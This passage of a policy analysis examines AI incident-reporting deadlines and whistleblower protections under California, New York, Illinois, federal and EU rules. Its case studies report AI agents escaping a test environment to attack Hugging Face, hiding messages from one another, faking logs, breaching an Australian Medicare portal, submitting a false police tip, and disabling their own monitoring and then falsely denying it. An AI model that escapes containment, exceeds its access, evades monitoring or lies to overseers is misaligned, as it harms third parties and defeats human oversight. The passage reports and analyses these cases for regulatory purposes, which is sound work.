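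The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement for lost control and for unauthorized access to weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' text lists "loss of control of such model" with no further condition. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets this as requiring developers to report, within 72 hours, any model that breaks out of its testing environment.

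That reading is plausible, but the bill doesn't define loss of control. An agent that opens one web page it was told to avoid has arguably escaped control, and a cautious lawyer might report every such case. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the Attorney General's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If six developers each reported 80 incidents a year, an office would receive 480 reports, or about nine a week. A small staff could read that many short reports, but investigating all of them would take far more people.

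A better trigger for reporting might be a model gaining access to someone else's system without permission or defeating a control meant to contain it, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Developers could record trivial failures and report them together every three months, along with the summaries of in-house risk that the largest developers already file.

### How long developers have

Besides AI rules, the table includes rules for cybersecurity and data breaches, because legislators have borrowed from them and because one AI incident can trigger several rules at once.

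| Rule | Event | When the clock starts | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | Developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | Developer learns enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
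| All three state laws | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer discovers the risk | 24 hours |
| California's November 2026 plan, a proposal | Most critical safety incidents | Not yet settled | 48 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Critical safety incident, more broadly defined | Developer learns enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
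| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Developer learns its model was involved | 2 days |
| Same code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days |
| Same code | Death | Same | 10 days |
| Same code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | Same | 15 days |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, in force | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Organization becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours, where feasible |
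| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, once its final rule takes effect | Substantial cyber incident | Organization reasonably believes one has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment |
| US securities rule for listed companies, in force | Material cybersecurity incident | Company decides the incident is material | 4 business days |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines, measured in days.

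When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a developer "discovers" an incident when an engineer first suspects one or when the legal department agrees that it meets the definition. Illinois leaves less room for delay because the period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even without a formal decision. New York joins that test with "or" to a second one based on a formal determination. The act doesn't specify that the earlier date controls, so a developer might argue for the later one, though this would help little if the developer also had to meet the Illinois deadline.

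The securities rule allows the most delay because the reporting period doesn't start until a company decides that an incident is material. Regulators anticipated this and required companies to decide "without unreasonable delay".

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act shows what can happen when legislators set a reporting deadline and leave the definitions for later. Congress passed it in March 2022 with a 72-hour reporting window and told the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to write a rule saying which organizations and incidents it would cover. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule, so more than three years after the law passed, nobody yet had to report anything under the 72-hour requirement.

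### One incident under every rule

Suppose a large developer's frontier model escapes during a test on Monday, March 1, 2027, and gets into a hospital company's network. The company has hospitals in the United States and Ireland and is listed on an American stock exchange. Some of its systems fail, and a delay in treatment injures a patient.

At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the hospital company realizes that an intruder has seen patients' records. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the developer learns that its model had carried out the intrusion and that a patient was hurt. On Thursday, the hospital company decides that the incident is material to investors. At 9 a.m. on Friday, the developer's lawyers formally determine that it was a critical safety incident.

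| Due | Who reports | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Developer | 24-hour rule in all three states, if patients are still in danger |
| Friday, March 5, 9 a.m. | Developer | California's proposed 48 hours, if the clock starts on discovery |
| Friday, March 5 | Developer | EU code, if the disruption to the hospitals is serious and irreversible |
| Friday, March 5, 9 a.m. | Hospital company | EU data protection rule |
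| Friday, March 5, 9 a.m. | Hospital company | US cyber incident act, if its rule covers the company and is in effect |
| Saturday, March 6, 9 a.m. | Developer | Illinois; New York, counting from reasonable belief; FRONTIER Act, if enacted |
| Monday, March 8, 9 a.m. | Developer | New York, if the clock starts with the formal determination |
| Monday, March 8 | Developer | EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach |
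| Wednesday, March 10 | Hospital company | US securities rule |
| Thursday, March 18 | Developer | California's current 15 days; EU code, for serious harm to health |

If the patient had died, the EU code would have required a report on the death by March 13.

If the model did all the same things but no patient got hurt, the developer would not have to report to California, New York or Illinois unless the model had deceived it in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. The hospital company would still have to report the stolen records to a data protection office in Dublin within three days.

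California's long reporting window will matter less from January 2027, when the same developers will have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. Most will probably send California the same report at the same time. According to CalMatters, the November report recommends cutting California's window to 48 hours, but the state would then get the information only about a day sooner. The report also recommends expanding what developers must report, which would have a larger effect.

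### The case for speed

If an agent finds a weakness in software that many companies use, a fast report could let officials warn those companies before another agent finds it. An office that receives reports from every developer can also notice patterns that no single company could see, such as models from three labs escaping in the same month.

Early reports also help investigators. Companies routinely delete computer logs after a few weeks to save space, but an official who learns of an incident within three days can ask for the logs before they are deleted. A company also has less time to settle on a flattering account before anyone asks questions. If California gains the power to order an emergency shutdown, the state will need prompt reports to know when to use that power.

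But a report will usually come too late to stop an attack by AI agents. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. California alleges that the whole attack lasted about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Even if OpenAI had noticed the attack as soon as it began, a report filed at New York's 72-hour deadline would have arrived after the attack ended.

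### The case against speed, and staged reports

First accounts of an incident are often wrong. When Hugging Face described the breach on July 16, it didn't know that the attacker was a group of OpenAI's models. A developer that has to report within 48 hours may name the wrong cause, and officials may then warn the wrong people. The engineers who understand the incident best are also trying to contain it, and answering lawyers' questions takes time away from that work.

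Short deadlines can also flood an agency with unimportant reports. Britain's data protection regulator saw signs of this after the European 72-hour rule took effect in May 2018. That September, its deputy commissioner James Dipple-Johnstone said the regulator was getting about 500 calls a week about breaches on its phone line, and roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that they didn't need to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to put people at high risk.

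American investors had a similar problem. After the four-business-day rule took effect in December 2023, some companies filed the form for material incidents before they knew whether their incidents were material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, asked companies to report incidents they were still assessing under a different heading so that investors could tell which ones mattered.

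These examples show that companies overreport when they are unsure what they must report, which is a reason to define it clearly. They are weaker evidence about whether an AI office would be overwhelmed, because the European rule covers millions of organizations and the frontier laws cover only a handful.

The best-known evidence that reporting works comes from laws requiring companies to tell people when their data has been breached. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states as they adopted these laws between 2002 and 2009, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6 percent on average. This modest benefit may have come from people canceling their cards, companies improving their security, or both. The study didn't test whether a 72-hour deadline works better than a 15-day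 one, and victims of identity theft can take precautions that victims of a runaway AI model can't.

Staged reporting addresses most of the objections to short deadlines. The developer sends a few sentences right away, adds details as it learns them and explains the cause when it has finished investigating. European data protection law already lets organizations provide information in phases. The EU code goes further and calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

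The state laws require only the first stage. Their initial reports are short enough for a 72-hour deadline to be reasonable, but amendments are optional, so officials might never learn why an incident happened. New York could correct this without new legislation because, as Pozza and colleagues note, its office may write rules requiring more information after a critical safety incident. Requiring a final report within 60 days would be a sensible start.

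### How the rules would have handled the incidents of 2026

#### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using, and about 700 joined the attack.

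Nobody was injured, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion, so the attack could have counted only as deception of the developer. SB 53 excludes such deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The text therefore doesn't clearly support KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. According to an independent investigation by METR, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like subverting the developer's monitoring.

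It is harder to say whether this happened in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A group of agents that hides its activity and attacks another company seems more likely to cause a catastrophe than one that doesn't. But the agents' target was a set of test answers, and a developer could reasonably argue that this was far from causing mass death. State officials decided that the incident did not meet the definition, and a court might have agreed. The definition needs rewriting because it leaves so much doubt about the first major case.

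SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline was probably not the problem. OpenAI publicly announced its models' involvement on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. If the law had covered the incident and OpenAI had discovered it that week, it could have reported on time.

But OpenAI was slow to detect the attack. Hugging Face noticed and stopped it days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. OpenAI has acknowledged that it saw irregular activity as early as May. The outside investigators agreed to examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, and not to judge how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". Under a rule based on reasonable belief, whether a report was months late could depend on the answer.

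#### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

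The delay was longer than any window in the table, but none of the three state laws would have required a report, because a breach without an injury doesn't count as an incident. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it waited far too long to tell the victim. If it found out only when it searched its old records after the Hugging Face attack, its monitoring had failed, and no reporting deadline would have started until that search.

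A report to California might not have reached Australia anyway. The California and Illinois laws let officials share incident reports with the federal government and state bodies, but don't mention foreign governments. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which could include a foreign government. A duty to tell the victim directly would be simpler. It would have required OpenAI to contact the Australian government itself, without waiting for a California official to decide that the matter was important.

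#### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

The state definitions clearly don't cover this incident. No one was hurt, the model wasn't deceiving its developer, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model that may not have used enough computing to count as a frontier model. Excluding this incident is easier to defend than excluding the Hugging Face case, because a state emergency office doesn't need a report within 72 hours about a message that went into a spam folder. But the police needed to know quickly, because a detective who believed the tip could have questioned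 or even arrested an innocent person.

#### Agents that turned off their monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that one agent then falsely denied weakening the monitoring. OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence in carrying out a task, but had no satisfying explanation.

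This incident comes closer to the state definition than the more famous ones do. The agents were doing real work, so the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply, and the false denial looks like deception of the developer. The company makes the first judgment about whether the behavior showed increased catastrophic risk. The public has no right to see any report OpenAI may have filed with California.

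#### Incidents that developers don't notice

Mission Local mentions other cases that SB 53 didn't cover, including Anthropic and Meta models that got into other organizations' systems and OpenAI agents that hijacked a German website in May. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

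All the reporting windows in the table depend on what somebody knows, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring and may never have to report at all. OpenAI's August proposal to require developers to watch for serious incidents during training and testing would address this directly.

Legislators could also start the reporting period when a careful developer would have discovered the incident. Federal privacy rules for health records already treat a breach as discovered on the first day an organization would have known of it through reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to defend its response to the warning signs in May. But a company might not know it had missed a deadline until a court ruled that it had. A fair version would penalize careless monitoring, but not a failure to catch something that good monitoring would also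 have missed.

A good definition and good monitoring won't help if a company hides an incident. Uber concealed a 2016 breach affecting 57 million people for about a year, although state laws required it to notify many of them. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states. Under each of the three state AI laws, the penalty for a large developer that hid a critical safety incident for the first time would be at most $1 million.

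OpenAI has promised to disclose more than the state laws require. Reuters reports that on September 16 the company published a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models and said it would lean toward openness "even when significance is uncertain". That standard is much broader than SB 53's, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, under laws much broader than SB 53. The complaint alleges that the company violated California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, generally defined as an unreasonable interference with the community's rights or safety. Neither claim requires the attack to have been a critical safety incident.

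According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments ran under strict controls while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. Bonta wants the court to order changes to how the company develops and tests models, impose financial penalties and make it give up profits from the practices at issue.

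OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Pusateri said the company had strengthened its safeguards since the attack and published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The claim about misleading the public may be easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements about its controls with its records. The nuisance claim is more novel, though California courts have applied nuisance law broadly before. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier. OpenAI can reply that lead paint poisoned children in thousands of houses, while its agents' attack on Hugging Face injured no one.

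Pusateri's point that other labs have the same problem is a weak defense, since a company can be careless even if its competitors are too. It is a better argument for a general rule, because a lawsuit can change one company's practices, but a reporting law would also apply to Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The suit also shows how hard it is for a state to get information about incidents that no reporting duty covers. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to a CyberScoop report quoted by The Vanguard USA, the complaint says OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The Attorney General's office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions about the 80 or more times the company lost control of its agents. With a broader definition of a critical safety incident,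 the state could have received a short report on each loss of control as OpenAI discovered it, and could have asked about the pattern before the attack on Hugging Face.

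## Whether whistleblower rules protect the people who know most

An employee can tell the state about an incident that the company has no duty to report or has decided to hide. The company may then fire the employee, cancel their shares or sue them for breach of confidentiality. Whistleblower laws exist to prevent this, but most suit AI badly because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts.

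California's general whistleblower rule, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is typical. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information "discloses a violation of a law", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. An accountant who finds false invoices can rely on it, but a researcher who finds that a new model can help an untrained person make nerve gas may have nothing illegal to report, because California has no rule on how safe a model must be before release.

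Federal law leaves much the same gap. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. The rules for private companies mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government, before the Hugging Face attack, that a model might escape its test environment.

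### The 2024 dispute at OpenAI

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to disparage it. Refusing to sign put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He refused anyway, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

A confidentiality agreement protects particular information, but a promise not to disparage a company, like this one, also bars criticism based on public facts. According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that the agreement also barred people from revealing that they had signed it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

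In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who raise safety concerns, set up anonymous reporting channels, and not punish anyone who went public after other channels failed. SB 53 later required a version of the anonymous channel but doesn't protect people who go public.

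### Who may report what under SB 53

SB 53's special protection covers only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text in AGORA. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a broad reading that includes anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, and a narrow reading that includes only the team that deals with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide between them, but until then employees can't be sure whether they are covered before they report.

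Employees may also have to guess whether their employer counts as a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. If an employer qualifies, the whistleblower rules cover all its foundation models, including those below the computing threshold. An employee can therefore report a danger from a small model even though the company doesn't have to report incidents involving it.

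SB 53 protects covered employees who report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The second category is the law's main advance, because it covers dangers even when no law has been broken. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information, so a reasonable mistake doesn't forfeit the protection.

But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A researcher who expected a model to help a poisoner kill 30 people would not meet this test, and LawAI points out that neither would one who expected it to contribute to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. Few researchers could estimate the number of victims with confidence, which may discourage some from reporting. LawAI had suggested the simpler federal standard of a "substantial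 and specific danger" in its comments on the draft report by Newsom's working group.

The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' incident reports. It also omits journalists, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

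An employee's protected warning may achieve little if the danger it describes is legal. The Attorney General can sue over a violation of SB 53, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when a company has broken no law. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymized summary of employees' reports, so legislators will at least learn what kinds of dangers they describe.

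### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. It must leave out any officer or director accused in the report.

Anonymity may not last long in a small team. If only five people saw a test result, a manager can probably work out who complained about it, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the employee. Under the law, good faith is enough to submit a report, but the employee needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore be identified and fired.

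Many insiders don't know what reporting channels they have. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* says that one insider surveyed by an advocacy group felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's procedures. SB 53 addresses this fairly well by requiring every frontier developer to post a workplace notice of covered employees' rights or send those employees a notice each year.

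### Proving retaliation

Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher three weeks after the researcher reports to the Attorney General. The researcher must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate reasons. Bad performance reviews would help the company prove this, unless they began only after the report, in which case they would help the researcher.

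This arrangement is useful because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its motives, which can be hard to judge from outside. For example, in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety in the preceding weeks, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was for sex discrimination against a male employee and had nothing to do with those concerns. The executive denies the allegation. SB 53's rule on dangers probably wouldn't have helped the executive, since the concerns don't seem to have involved catastrophic risk.

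A court can temporarily block a dismissal if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The court must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other employees from speaking up, and its order stays in effect during an appeal. A successful employee can also recover attorney's fees.

The fines for retaliation are much weaker, because SB 53's $1 million penalty doesn't apply and the maximum is the $10,000 per violation in the general Labor Code. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.002 percent of the total. Private lawsuits might deter companies more, but lawyers disagree about what an employee could win. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, while LawAI expects that whistleblowers can claim damages. SB 53 preserves remedies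 available under other laws, which supports LawAI's view.

SB 53 only partly solves the problem Kokotajlo faced. A frontier developer can't enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. But the law doesn't mention taking back equity, as the San Francisco Public Press points out, and it doesn't ban agreements not to criticize the company in public.

### What the legislature removed

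In July 2025 the bill protected employees and contractors of large developers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Earlier drafts had also covered board members and corporate officers. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators narrowed the protection between September 2 and 5, days before the final votes, to cover only employees in safety roles. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. The Senate Rules Committee withheld its communications with Wiener's office, so the public record doesn't show who asked for the changes.

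The same investigation compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads. Those laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, even if the hazard breaks no law. By that standard, the final version of SB 53 is unusually narrow.

But SB 53 does protect people who report dangers before harm occurs, contrary to the newspaper's conclusion. The newspaper seems to have confused the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires an injury, with the separate rule on reporting dangers. A catastrophic risk, by definition, hasn't happened yet. The newspaper also wrote that Newsom's working group had recommended protecting contractors, but passages that AIWI quoted show that the group treated this as an open question with benefits and drawbacks.

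### Three people with the same warning

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has a frontier model that can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The company plans to release it next week. Three people want to warn the Attorney General.

The first, a researcher on the safety team, is clearly a covered employee, and a nerve agent could easily kill more than 50 people. SB 53 protects the report even if the release would be legal. It would not protect a newspaper interview, however urgent the danger.

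The second is an engineer who works on the company's billing system and saw the test results in a shared folder. This engineer is probably not a covered employee. If the company skipped an outside review that its framework promised before release, it violated SB 53, and the engineer can report that under the general Labor Code. If the framework promised no review, the engineer has no clear protection in California, even though the danger to the public is the same.

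The third works for an outside testing firm that the developer hired to evaluate the model. SB 53 protects only the developer's own employees, so it wouldn't stop the developer from cutting off the evaluator's access or ending the firm's contract. LawAI suggests that a court might treat a contractor who worked full-time for the developer for years as an employee, but someone with a separate employer would have a much weaker case.

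An outside evaluator may know more about a model's dangers than almost anyone at the company that built it, but testing firms have commercial reasons to stay quiet. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the labs. Whistleblower protection could make the worst consequences of speaking up less likely, though it wouldn't remove that pressure.

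### Broader protection in Illinois and New York

Illinois copied California's covered-employee rule into its frontier law and added the state emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It left out the provisions on attorney's fees, injunctions and the burden of proof, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text. The state's general Whistleblower Act is broader than California's, so these omissions matter less than they might seem.

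Since 2025, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, that act has protected employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" to a government agency or a supervisor. Illinois, like New York, therefore protects more than reports of illegal acts, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only state that does. The billing engineer would have protection in Illinois even if the release were legal. An employee who wins can get reinstatement, back pay, attorney's fees, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages and a $10,000 penalty paid by the employer. The act also covers many contractors, but not those who run an independent business, work without the company's direction and do work outside its usual business or premises.

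The frontier law's addition to this act protects good-faith reports of violations but, unlike the older rules, doesn't specify who must receive them. An employee could argue that it covers telling a journalist, though no court has decided this.

New York legislators removed the whistleblower section from the RAISE Act before it passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, covers more people than SB 53. Since January 2022 it has protected current employees, former employees and independent contractors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022). It covers reports of a violation of any law or of a substantial and specific danger.

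To qualify for protection, an independent contractor must do work that furthers the company's business, according to JD Supra. A freelance tester hired directly by a developer would probably qualify. An employee of a testing firm would have more difficulty, because the developer's contract is with the firm rather than the tester.

| | California's special rule for AI | Illinois's general law | New York's general law | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
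|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force, with an AI addition from January 1, 2027 | In force | Bill, not passed |
| Who it protects | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and many contract workers | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks only | Substantial and specific dangers | Substantial and specific dangers | Substantial and specific dangers to which the company failed to respond appropriately |
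| Violations it covers | SB 53; the general Labor Code covers other laws | State and federal law | Any law, rule or regulation | Federal law related to AI |

The stronger state laws may not help most of the people concerned. California's rules apply to people with California employment contracts, and many frontier researchers work in San Francisco. Those researchers probably couldn't rely on New York or Illinois law just because their employer also has an office in one of those states.

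### Proposals to protect more people

California's November 2026 report recommends extending SB 53's protections to contractors and former employees. This would help freelance testers and could stop developers from silencing former employees by threatening their equity. The legislature would still have to decide whether "contractors" includes the employees of outside testing firms. It could easily add a phrase to cover them, and doing so would matter more if the state also required outside verifiers to work inside the labs.

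Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors and former employees nationwide. It would protect reports of substantial dangers and of security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An employee could therefore report poorly secured model weights before anyone had stolen them. Protected reports could go to regulators, the Attorney General, members of Congress or a supervisor.

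The remedies would include reinstatement, compensation and double back pay. Employers couldn't use a contract to make employees give up these rights or force them to take retaliation disputes to private arbitration. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly the same protections. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

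Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps:

1. The employee must show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, so almost any response could give the company a defense.
2. The bill protects reports of federal violations but not state ones, so it wouldn't cover a report that a company had broken SB 53.
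3. It doesn't cover employees of outside testing organizations.
4. It doesn't clearly protect unvested equity or stop a company from using an employee's visa status against them.

The first requirement has a defensible purpose, since it encourages employees to give the company a chance to fix the problem. But an employee can't easily know whether the company's response was adequate, especially if the company keeps the details secret. Gitau and colleagues would remove the requirement. They would also cover outside testers by protecting anyone a developer gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They propose fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, which would be up to $5 million for a company with $500 million in revenue.

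### Rewards and the evidence from securities law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud, but early claims usually failed. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote the provision, complained that the Labor Department's narrow reading had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Gitau and colleagues recount that many of the employees had worked for a private subsidiary instead of the public company. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) by the law professor Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6 percent of the cases decided at the first stage in the law's first three years.

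Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors. Frontier AI laws could start with the same gaps. A researcher with a contract at a developer's subsidiary, or a tester with a contract at an evaluation firm, might lose a case because the contract is not with the developer itself.

Even a good law against retaliation is meant only to leave whistleblowers no worse off than before. Oldham's withdrawn ballot measure would have gone further by paying them 15 to 25 percent of the penalties a company paid. A similar Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) program, created in 2010, pays 10 to 30 percent of penalties when they exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2 billion to over 400 people.

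Those totals show that people use the program, but not how much fraud would have stayed hidden without it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, offers better evidence from 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that rewards help.

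The study also shows why people might want a reward. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. This figure relies on the employees' own accounts and leaves out people who reported a problem quietly and kept their jobs.

Rewards would work poorly under the present frontier laws because the penalties are small. A reward of 15 to 25 percent of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $150,000 to $250,000. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million, and a 25 percent reward would match that only if the penalty reached about $8 million. Under Oldham's measure, a $225 million penalty would have produced a reward of about $34 million to $56 million.

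A reward based on penalties does nothing for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, since there is no penalty to share. Such rewards therefore suit violations such as a skipped safety test or a false public statement. Protection from retaliation matters much more for people who report lawful dangers.

### Employers' objections

SB 53 already limits the risk that whistleblowers will expose developers' trade secrets. It protects reports to officials and inside the company, not leaks to competitors, and it exempts employees' reports from public records requests. Before passing a report to another part of government, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Developers worry that more whistleblower protection will expose their secrets, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people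 would increase the number who might use the law unfairly. But extending protection to contractors wouldn't give them access to any secrets they don't already have.

Protecting disclosures to the public would be riskier. Gitau and colleagues would allow them when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. That could save lives if officials ignored a warning, but a published method for defeating a model's safeguards against weapons advice can't be taken back. A law could reduce this risk by protecting only the details the public needs to understand the danger.

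*More on SB 53*, an Out of Control newsletter post written before the bill passed, warned that the bill could become a "layoff shield" because an employee who expected to lose their job could file a weak claim and get a court to freeze the dismissal for months. The final law reduces this danger somewhat, because a court needs reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred and can't stop a company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct. LawAI points out that employees who report violations under California's general law can already seek similar injunctions, so this is not a new burden specific to AI companies.

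The newsletter suggested making employees post a bond, which would discourage bad claims but also good ones from people who had just lost their income. Faster appeals would be fairer because they would shorten the wait for a company that had done nothing wrong without making claims more expensive to bring.

Mistaken reports are likely, because experts often disagree about how dangerous a model is. They should do a company little harm if the officials who receive them can quickly tell a serious danger from a misunderstanding. LawAI thinks the Attorney General's office will need specialized expertise to do this. In preliminary results from AIWI's survey, very few insiders trusted the government to handle a report quickly and knowledgeably.

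Out of Control also objected that the quarterly briefings for directors would create a paper trail for lawyers suing the company, and that directors would respond by writing records to protect themselves instead of making models safer. It proposed sending reports to the board's audit or ethics committee, which would pass only important ones to the full board. That would keep minor complaints off the board's agenda, but the committee might hold back a warning the other directors needed to see. Letting the whistleblower appeal to the full board would reduce that risk.

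## Whether states have the legal power to make these rules

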